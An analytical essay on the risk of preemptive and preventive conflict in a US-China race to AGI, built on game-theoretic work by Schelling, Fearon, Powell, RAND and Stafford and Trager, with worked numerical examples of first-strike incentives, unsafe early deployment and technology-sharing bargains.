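The AI race experiment's largest omission is enmity. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard gambles because it would rather risk a shared disaster than let its rival win. Participants in the experiment lost a £2 prize if their rival won, but they could not cause a disaster that harmed both players. We therefore can't infer from their behavior whether the enmity between two particular states is closer to 0.3 or 0.9. A better test of the model would let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, start some players behind, and vary how much each loses when the other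 wins.

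## Does being level give either side a reason to strike first?

Being level becomes dangerous when whoever moves first is much more likely to win, but it does not by itself give either side a reason to attack. A first move can change the odds most when the rivals are level. In an AI race, a first move could be attacking the rival's programme or deploying one's own system before it is safe.

### How fear feeds on itself

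The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is the classic account of how two sides that both want peace might end up fighting. Schelling imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Schelling asked whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two rational people who both understood their predicament.

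A simple example shows how the multiplier could work. Suppose each of two states has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear. Each percentage point in one state's chance of attacking also makes the other more afraid, which adds half a point to the other's chance. The 5 per cent chance on one side adds 2.5 points on the other, which adds 1.25 points on the first side, and so on, until each state has a 10 per cent chance of attacking. If each point adds 0.8 points, the chance settles at 25 per cent. If each adds a full point, the chance keeps rising until an attack is certain.

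How easily fear leads a state to attack depends on how much it would gain by striking first. If it would be no better off striking first than being struck, fear gives it no reason to attack, and the multiplier disappears.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) thinks that two states could easily solve the problem by talking if neither wants to attack unless the other does. He finds it far-fetched that they would fail to. He also cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that fear of a first strike does not spiral between rational adversaries.

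### When no peaceful bargain will hold

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Talking does not help because neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help either, because the one who is killed cannot punish the other for breaking the promise.

States are in the same position if striking first improves their odds enough. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 to each of them, and a peaceful deal gives A a share x and B the rest. A wins a war with probability *f* if it attacks first and *s* if B does, and war costs them *a* and *b*. Attacking is worth f − a to A, so A keeps the deal only if

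x > f − a.

Attacking is worth (1 − s) − b to B, so B keeps the deal only if 1 − x is larger than that, which simplifies to

x < s + b.

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

f − s < a + b.

For peace to hold, the first-move advantage times the value of the prize must be less than what war would cost the two sides together. If it is more, one side will always want to attack, however they divide the prize.

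Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. If the rivals are level and moving first makes no difference, both would keep any deal that gives A between 40 and 60. If A would win 90 per cent of the time whoever attacked first, both would keep any deal that gives A between 80 and 100. The two ranges are equally wide, so the level race is no more dangerous than the lopsided one.

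If the level rivals have a first-move advantage of 30 points, each wins 65 per cent of the time if it attacks and 35 per cent if it is attacked. A needs more than 55 to stay peaceful, but B will attack unless A gets less than 45, so no deal works. With an advantage of 10 points, both sides would accept a deal that gives A between 45 and 55, so peace is possible but harder to arrange than with no first-move advantage.

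Parity matters because it leaves the most room for a first-move advantage. A state that will almost certainly win anyway gains little from surprise, and a state that will almost certainly lose doesn't gain much either. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war is its share of the total strength, and surprise doubles the attacker's strength:

| Odds without surprise | Stronger side wins if it attacks | Stronger side wins if attacked | First-move advantage |
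|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 75–25 | 86% | 60% | 26 points |
| 90–10 | 95% | 82% | 13 points |
| 99–1 | 99.5% | 98% | 1.5 points |

If the two sides' combined losses from war would equal 20 per cent of the prize, no deal holds in the first two rows, but deals exist in the last two. So the same surprise attack threatens peace in a close race but not in a very lopsided one. A modest lead makes only a small difference, as it does for effort.

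Fearon's condition applies only when attacking improves a state's chance of winning. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending without improving the odds, the range of workable deals narrows but does not vanish. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive, because states that care most about survival will not want to risk total defeat.

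### Why secure retaliation removes the temptation

A state that can hit back after being attacked increases the attacker's losses from war, which widens the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, restates Fearon's condition in terms of how much of the prize a war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent, a first-move advantage of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning rules out peace. If it destroys half, no first-move advantage is large enough to rule out peace, because even an attacker certain to win would get only half the prize.

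Nuclear retaliation could do an attacker far more harm than any prize is worth, but a frightened state might still attack if it thought war was coming anyway. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) describes how a preemptive strike may then look like the least bad option, despite terrible retaliation. Suppose a state would lose 100 if it were struck first and 90 if it struck first, because the victim's surviving missiles would hit back. Striking makes sense only if the state is more than 90 per cent sure that the other is about to attack. If a first strike would disarm the victim and the attacker would lose only 10, it need only be more than 10 per cent sure. Powell also showed that crises can stay completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and set out general conditions that ensure this.

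In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (December 1960), Schelling wrote that perhaps the most important requirement for the United States was a force that could survive an attack. Such a force would reduce the danger from false alarms as well as from deliberate aggression, because a government that knows it can retaliate later doesn't have to act on the first warning.

### Attacking a rival's AI programme

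In a close race, sabotaging first gives a clear advantage if the victim cannot respond. An attack that sets the rival back three months decides who reaches AGI first if the gap is one month, but not if the gap is two years. If the victim can do the same to the attacker, both lose three months and the order stays the same.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no state would make an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, because its rivals would sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But the threat of sabotage would deter states only if each could still carry it out after being attacked. If the first attack also removed the victim's ability to respond, each side would have a reason to strike first.

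According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate that AGI might be so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that it could launch a first cyberattack that completely disabled the enemy's ability to launch one in return.

Fearon doubts that AGI could do the same to nuclear forces. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state could keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and that a general could choose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict. If missile defences became very good, a state could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. A disarming strike would also need a huge number of things to go right in one operation that nobody could test beforehand. Fearon concludes that the chance of AGI delivering a decisive weapon is too small to justify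 preemptive attacks.

His argument applies better to the survival of states than to the survival of AI programmes. A state with secure nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, but it is less clear that it would start a nuclear war over a sabotaged data centre, so its programme could remain a tempting target. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger propose making the American AI industry more resilient, together with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. This is close to Schelling's advice about nuclear forces, and would reduce the gain from attacking first without requiring the rivals to trust each other.

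### Deploying an unsafe system first

A state can also try to win by deploying its AI before its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a working paper in finance, models two states that are equally able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost. It wins the prize if its system is safe, but if the system isn't safe, a disaster harms both states equally.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 100. For either state,

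deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −10,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.5 × 100 = −50.

Both sides would prefer that nobody deployed, but deploying first is worth 40 more than coming second. If the disaster is ten times worse, deploying first is worth −460 and coming second −500. The difference is still 40 because the expected harm from the disaster is the same whoever deploys.

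In this example, a state prefers to deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than 20. Counting the risk of disaster, deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because both states rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. With the larger disaster, the upper limit rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20, so greater danger enlarges the region without slowing the race.

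Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that holds back its missiles keeps the existing peace, so it has more reason to wait when war would be more destructive. In the AGI model, a state that holds back still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails.

### Does the danger really drop out?

Tan's result assumes that the second state to deploy gets almost nothing. That is probably too pessimistic if Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser could still protect its territory, but giving the loser a modest share of the prize doesn't change the result much. If the loser received 20 per cent of the prize, the lower limit would rise only from 20 to 33. The suicide region disappears when the loser's share reaches about 45 per cent, or nearly 50 per cent with the larger disaster.

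The assumption about waiting matters more. In Tan's model, safety research reduces the risk over time, but states choose only between deploying now and watching the rival deploy now, so the model leaves out the possibility that both will wait. Suppose instead that if one state holds back, the rival deploys immediately with some probability, and otherwise nothing changes. In the original example, a state loses 50 by coming second and 10 by deploying first, so it should deploy if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival is about to. With the larger disaster, the losses are 500 and 460, and the chance must be above 92 per cent.

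Greater danger therefore slows the race unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy. The suicide region is the extreme case of Schelling's reciprocal fear, in which neither side has any hope that the other will hold back. In Stafford and colleagues' model, which allows both states to wait, some improvements in safety make the rivals stop waiting, the opposite of Tan's result.

Tan defends his assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so a state should expect its rival to keep accelerating. He contrasts his paper with a RAND model of whether to race at all. In that model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that both sides can stably cooperate on safe development if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of building AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think cooperation is possible. They call the race a trust dilemma,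 in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Company leaders' calls to slow down together suggest that at least some people in the race see it this way.

The danger can also make a state hurry if it thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40 per cent, and again counts a disaster as a loss of 100. It should then deploy first for any prize, however small, because by its own estimate that makes a disaster less likely. Each side may think the other is the more careless one. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified joining the race in much the same way.

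Tan considers states that are level in the race, and he suggests that a clear lead would make waiting easier. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the competition and work on safety. Near the end of the race, however, a trailing state that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Adding decisive weapons and preemptive strikes

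*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, which they play once, the economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough in AGI, lets the two countries play repeatedly, and allows preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since rivals who will meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. Fearon's gunslingers suggest one reason repeated play might not help, which is that a state that has lost for good cannot punish anyone.

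Root's last extension adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on stopping the spread. Shared danger doesn't affect the decision in Tan's model, but it can in Root's. The payoffs in both models are assumptions, so neither shows how close the United States and China are to attacking each other.

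### How often do states strike first out of fear?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that preemptive wars almost never happen. An article from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, reports that he found only three in the previous century: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the article, they are rare because governments can seldom be sure whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or defensive.

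Fearon's account of July 1914 weakens even the first of the three. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. They began to worry about the advantage only late in the crisis, and the political damage from attacking first weighed against it to the end. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle and rarely cause a war on their own.

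But Reiter's count may understate the temptation to strike first, because governments that see the danger take steps to avoid it. They build forces that can survive an attack, as Schelling urged, and stay out of confrontations that might get out of hand. Trager (2024) models this caution in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* and finds that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If so, preemptive wars are rare partly because states fear them, and the record is a weaker guide to a new technology for which states have not yet built comparable protections.

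Reiter's count is still good evidence that level rivals do not routinely attack out of fear, but it does not cover early deployment because it includes only wars. A government might release an unsafe system because it expected its rival to do so first, even if it would never consider bombing the rival's data centres.

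## Why might one side attack before the gap changes?

A state may attack a rival that has no plans to attack it, because it expects the rival to be stronger later and cannot rely on the rival's promises today. This can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly and neither gains from surprise. The danger depends mainly on how far the balance of power is about to move, how quickly, and how long the change will last, and less on how far apart the rivals are today.

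### Why a rising state's promises fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon also applies the commitment problem to preventive war between a rising state and a declining one. Both would do better to divide the prize than to fight. But a division that suits both today will not suit the rising state once it is stronger, and nothing will then stop it from demanding more. The declining state will have to give way, because by then it would do badly in a war. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack by the rising state.

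The rising state can try to compensate for this by making large concessions while it is still weak. But it can concede only what it has today, and the declining state may stand to lose far more than that in later years. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces preemptive and preventive wars to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. A successful first strike is such a shift because it quickly changes each side's odds of winning.

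### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 in every period, where a period might be a year or several. A war costs each side 15, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and every later one. The declining side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war fought in the first period and a 20 per cent chance of winning a war fought later.

If the prize lasts for two periods, fighting at once gives the declining side an even chance of winning 200, at a cost of 15, so

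war is worth 0.5 × 200 − 15 = 85.

If the declining side keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, 100, in the first period. In the second period, a war would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 to it, so the rising side need only give it 5 to keep it from fighting. Peace can therefore be worth up to 105 to the declining side, and the rising side can prevent war by conceding enough in the first period.

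If the prize lasts for six periods,

war is worth 0.5 × 600 − 15 = 285.

Peace again gives the declining side at most 100 in the first period. Fighting later over the other five periods would be worth 0.2 × 500 − 15 = 85, so the rising side need not offer more than that for those periods. The best peace is therefore worth 185. The rising side cannot prevent war even by conceding everything it has in the first period. With these numbers, three periods are enough to make war the better choice, since war is worth 135 and peace 125.

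Attacking early leaves both sides worse off. If they split the prize evenly in every period, each would get 300 instead of the 285 it can expect from war. The declining side would even accept 100 in the first period and 37 in each later one. But once the rising side is stronger, it can expect 77 a period from fighting, after the cost of the war, so it would fight rather than leave its rival more than 23. The declining side therefore can't rely on a promise of 37, even if the government making it is sincere.

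Over six periods, war would have to cost the declining side more than 200, a third of everything at stake, before the first-period concession was enough to dissuade it from attacking.

### How much does the gap matter?

The same decline can be peaceful if it happens slowly. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls by 6 percentage points a period, from 50 per cent in the first period to 20 per cent in the sixth. The rising side can then keep the peace by giving its rival 80 in the first period, then 68, 56, 44, 32 and finally 5. These amounts add up to 285, which is what a war at the start would be worth to the declining side, and the declining side would never do better by fighting. The rising side always has enough to give because it has to make up for only one small drop at a time.

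To see how much the gap matters, compare five races that each last six periods, with any change coming all at once after the first:

| Side deciding whether to attack | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Value of war now | Value of the best peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, with a steady gap | 50% | 50% | 285 | 335 |
| Far behind, with a steady gap | 20% | 20% | 105 | 185 |
| Level, about to fall behind | 50% | 20% | 285 | 185 |
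| Far behind, about to fall further | 20% | 5% | 105 | 110 |
| Ahead, about to lose its lead | 80% | 50% | 465 | 335 |

A steady gap allows peace, whether it is large or small. War becomes the better choice for a level side about to fall well behind, and for a leader about to lose its lead. A side already far behind is easier to appease, because it would probably lose a war and so has little to gain from one. If it expected its chances of winning to fall from 20 per cent to zero, it would only just prefer to fight, by 105 to 100. The size of the gap therefore has some effect, because it limits how much a side still has to lose.

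A lead in AI might not much change a side's chances of winning a war, particularly against a rival with secure nuclear weapons.

### Losing touch or losing the lead

The table lists two possible attackers that writers often treat as one. A laggard might launch a preventive attack because the leader is about to pull away for good, and a leader might launch one because the laggard is about to catch up. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on the geopolitical risks of the AGI race, covers the two cases separately. It considers how American or Chinese leaders would respond if their rival seemed about to win, and how they would respond if they had already built AGI and then faced a challenge to their dominance.

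Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the laggard's position in the report *Superpowers and AGI*. He imagines that China reaches AGI before the United States. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that Washington could try to sabotage the Chinese systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The final option would be to use missiles and bombs. Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous choice in the passages TechRadar quotes, although the headline makes it sound like a recommendation.

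The leader in an AI race may be more likely to attack than the state behind it. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

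A state that already has AGI could have more reason to attack than a laggard. It knows what its own system can do, while the laggard has to guess what its rival's will be capable of. AGI might also give the leader better weapons and defences, which would make an attack easier. And as in the table, a leader may have more to lose. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger doesn't end when one state wins the race to AGI, and it may be greatest later, when the loser is about to build its own.

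There is also reason, in line with Mueller's warning, to worry more about the laggard. The worked example treats every lost point of odds as equally bad, but a government that cares most about survival may consider a fall from 20 per cent to zero much worse than a fall from 80 to 50. It might therefore take a desperate gamble that the example would rule out.

### RAND's four variables

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the main parts of the RAND framework in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the risk depends on four variables:

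- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects;
- how well the available preventive measures would work;
- how much they would cost;
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extortionate demands once the rival is stronger.

In this framework, conflict does not have to lead to war. In the worked example, the rising side demands everything its new strength allows. If the declining side instead expected an even split to last, peace would be worth 300 to it and war only 285, so it would have no reason to attack, however weak it became. A state's beliefs about its rival's intentions can therefore matter as much as its beliefs about the technology.

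RAND finds that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect change to be rapid and the first state to develop it to keep its lead. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems would remove much of that time. The sudden and gradual declines in the example differ in the same way.

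Clark concludes that politicians who understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to consider attacking, so informing them well could make war more likely. The alternative is to leave them uninformed and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark notes that most people would call leaving them uninformed crazy, but he does not think that settles the matter. An uninformed government might also panic when it finally noticed what its rival had built.

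Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues, in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), count preventive war among six paths to conflict. In another, a state with new advantages sees new opportunities for aggression, and attacks because it has become stronger rather than because it fears decline. According to RAND's summary, they think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further.

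These are good reasons to expect restraint in an ordinary crisis. They are weaker if one side believes it faces a permanent loss, because managing the crisis would not remove its reason to fight. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game that RAND researchers have begun using to study what might push players to fight.

### The Manhattan trap

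People who want the United States to race to superintelligence often assume that it would provide a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions imply the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, China would have a powerful reason to stop the United States from getting it, by force if necessary.

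Katzke and Futerman think the race would increase the risks of great-power war, losing control of the superintelligence, and undermining liberal democracy. Even the winner could therefore lose much of what it was racing to protect.

Their argument is aimed at people who hold both assumptions. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage can reject the conclusion, but then has less reason to race. A better reply is that the leader might win before the laggard could act. Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a related point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objecting to the idea of deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage. He argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack.

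Winning before the rival can act probably requires secrecy, which may be hard to achieve. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American security is good enough to stop it from tracking technical progress in US projects. If so, China would probably anticipate the shift.

### The fear that the winner will trample the loser

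In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest examine whether the United States could calm this fear by promising not to misuse its lead. The worst outcome, which they call "trampling", is that the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a government that believed in it might risk even nuclear war to prevent it. A private company's lead could also cause this fear. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

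Besides the usual commitment problem, American intentions may change once dominance is within reach, even if the same leaders are still in office. Patell and Guest put this risk into a formula. Suppose a preventive war would cost the rival *c*, trampling would cost it *V*, and it puts the chance that a restrained United States will turn aggressive at *p*. It keeps the peace only if

p ≤ c / V.

If the rival would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, it holds back as long as it thinks the chance of being trampled is no more than 30 per cent. If it sees being trampled as the end of the state and counts the loss as 1,000, the limit falls to 3 per cent.

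Doubt can keep a rival's estimate of its chance of being trampled below the limit at which it would attack. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether Washington would want to use it for trampling. If it puts these chances at 50, 40 and 25 per cent, the overall chance is 5 per cent. That is low enough for peace if its loss from being trampled would be 100, but not if it would be 1,000. Uncertainty therefore deters an attack only if the loss the rival fears is not too large. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any American dominance to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up.

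They then consider how the United States could make its promise more believable:

- **Spending money or resources now to show good faith.** This doesn't help much, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, and so would pay the same price.
- **Making a public promise.** American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power left to do so.
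- **Placing valuable assets in escrow, to be lost if the United States breaks its word.** This gives it a material reason to behave, but the assets must be worth at least as much as it would gain from trampling, which could be an enormous amount.
- **Building AI systems that cannot or will not help with trampling.** The rival would have to check that the systems really have these limits, that no secret data centre is training others without them, and that today's systems will not help to build unrestricted successors.

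Patell and Guest think no single measure is likely to prevent an attack. If a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, even all the measures together would probably fail. But if the rival is only worried about this, several partial measures might reduce its fear enough to keep it from attacking.

### What might hold an attacker back

The worked example assumes that war permanently settles the contest. Bombing a data centre or corrupting a training run would only gain the attacker time, because the victim could repair the damage and start again.

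Suppose the declining side gets a payoff of 50 a period until the balance shifts and 20 a period afterwards, and launching a strike lowers its total payoff by 15. A strike that delays the shift by one period gains it 30, or 15 net. A 5 per cent chance of starting a war that lowers its payoff by 300 would cancel that gain. If the strike delayed the shift by four periods, the net gain would be 105, and the chance of war would have to reach 35 per cent to cancel it. Whether a strike makes sense therefore depends heavily on how quickly the rival can rebuild.

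Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But an attacker may not need to hit that many. If AGI depends on training runs in a few enormous data centres, destroying those might cause a long delay. The RAND study that Clark quotes therefore recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites for AI development. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon Web Services data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. Such strikes can disable a data centre for a while, but stopping a national AI programme would be much harder.

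An attack could also escalate. In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded angrily to Stokes's report, likening talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and reminding readers that both countries have nuclear weapons. The editorial suggests that Chinese leaders would find it hard to dismiss a strike as a minor incident, though it doesn't show what Beijing would do. A covert cyberattack would be easier to overlook, and so may be more tempting.

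In the RAND study's worst case, which Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack. They would do so only if they believed that AGI was about to shift the balance of power irrevocably, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war. A government could easily hold one of these beliefs but is less likely to hold all three, particularly because it would have to believe that an attack on a nuclear power would stay limited.

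Many influential people in China also doubt that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, according to IAPS. While that view lasts, China has less reason to attack. But if the doubters are wrong, they may change their minds suddenly and late, when the United States is already far ahead. The shift would then look as abrupt to them as the one in the six-period example.

### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

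Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues groups the ways to avert a preventive strike by how they change the attacker's calculation. A state can harden, hide or duplicate its AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate so that the attacker expects to suffer too much harm. It can also make peace look more attractive by offering reassurance and rewards, such as openness about its work or a share of the technology.

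A state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify, so threats deter missile strikes better than cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations, which may be hard to trace. Protecting facilities works against anonymous attackers too, but hiding them makes it harder for a rival to see that the programme is not about to produce something decisive.

Sharing technology is the only one of these measures that makes the shift smaller. In the six-period example, if the rising side shared enough to keep its rival's chance of winning from falling below 40 per cent, the first-period concession would be just large enough to prevent war. But sharing means giving up part of the lead, and a leader that thinks the lead will keep it safe may refuse.

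Mazarr proposes a strategy that relies mostly on resilience and reassurance. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, be more open about their intentions, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also use new AI capabilities with restraint. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he wants the United States to protect its AI industry, improve its intelligence about Chinese progress, and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

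His case for reassurance depends on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and take years to produce practical advantages. Neither side would then face a single moment when it had to act or lose for good. He wrote in February 2026 that neither government seemed to expect such a moment and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. He concedes that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

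If his forecast is right, the race resembles the gradual decline in the example, where a peaceful deal was possible throughout. If it is wrong, the promises are of limited use, because a state that came to believe it was about to lose everything would have little reason to keep a promise not to attack. Much also depends on how much the United States invests. Investing enough to keep pace would hold the gap roughly steady and give neither side much reason to attack, but investing enough to pull far ahead would create the shift that the promises are supposed to make harmless.

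## How does the size of the prize change the answer?

A larger prize usually makes every kind of race more dangerous, but it can also change which kind is worse. In a Tullock contest, doubling the prize doubles both sides' effort however large the gap between them, and evenly matched rivals still try hardest. A larger prize also leaves less room for a deal that removes the temptation to strike first. In the earlier example, where the two sides would lose a combined 20 by going to war, no such deal exists for evenly matched rivals once the prize exceeds 60, or for rivals with 90–10 odds once it exceeds about 155.

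The size of the prize affects the risk of preventive war only if the balance of power is about to shift. In the six-period example, where war costs each side 15, a peaceful deal exists for any prize if the balance stays the same. But a side whose chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent prefers war once the prize is worth more than 7.5 a period. For a side about to fall from 20 per cent to zero, the threshold is 75 a period.

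In these calculations, a distant rival never becomes more dangerous than a level one. That changes if the prize is large enough to keep the distant rival racing when it would otherwise give up, or to make it gamble, as high enmity does in Stafford and colleagues' model of recklessness.

### Sharing technology to end a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing some of its technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and there appears to be no journal version.

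In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI. In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

The race has two prizes. The near-term prize is the value that ordinary discoveries provide in every later period. A state gets a discovery's full value if it alone has it, and half if both states do. The final prize is transformative AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period.

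Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Paying the laggard to stay out is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. While the laggard stands still, the gap grows until the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing technology avoids this commitment problem because the laggard remains as able to resume the race as it was at the start. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

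### Why the gap must sometimes be neither too large nor too small

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up on its own. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect, and it makes lopsided races safer than close ones.

If ordinary discoveries are worth more, a laggard keeps researching even when it has no chance of reaching transformative AI first. In one of the paper's examples of this, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. An exclusive discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and gains in the next period count for 95 per cent as much as gains now. Accidents reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 for every period in which one state does research. Transformative AI gives the winner a payoff of 1 a period and the loser a payoff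 of −4.

A discovery that the leader already has is worth 0.45 a period to the laggard, or 8.55 in present value. A 40 per cent chance of that is worth 3.4, while research costs the laggard only 1.25, including the cost of its own accidents, so even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps researching.

The leader gains 8.55 by keeping a discovery instead of sharing it. If this starts a race with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, the race lowers the leader's payoff by only about 6.4, so the leader breaks the deal. If the laggard has a real chance of winning, the leader must also consider losing the race to transformative AI, which would leave it 5 a period worse off, or 95 in today's terms. A few per cent chance of that loss is enough to make the leader keep sharing.

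| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race, because it might win | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the deal | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers to keep its discoveries | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks" effect. The bargain works only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to accept less than victory.

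A larger final prize can make the bargain easier. If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it has too little to lose. A larger near-term prize makes the bargain harder, and if it is large enough, no gap allows a deal. The Goldilocks pattern may not hold when accidents are very harmful, because the leader may then share with even a hopeless laggard to stop it experimenting.

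The danger in this model comes from accidents. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage for later work, so the paper shows when states would keep running risks together, but not when a laggard without a deal would attack. A deal is sometimes possible even with imperfect monitoring. In one variant, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. This works for some values, but the deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader makes no discoveries and has nothing left to share.

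### The nuclear bargain

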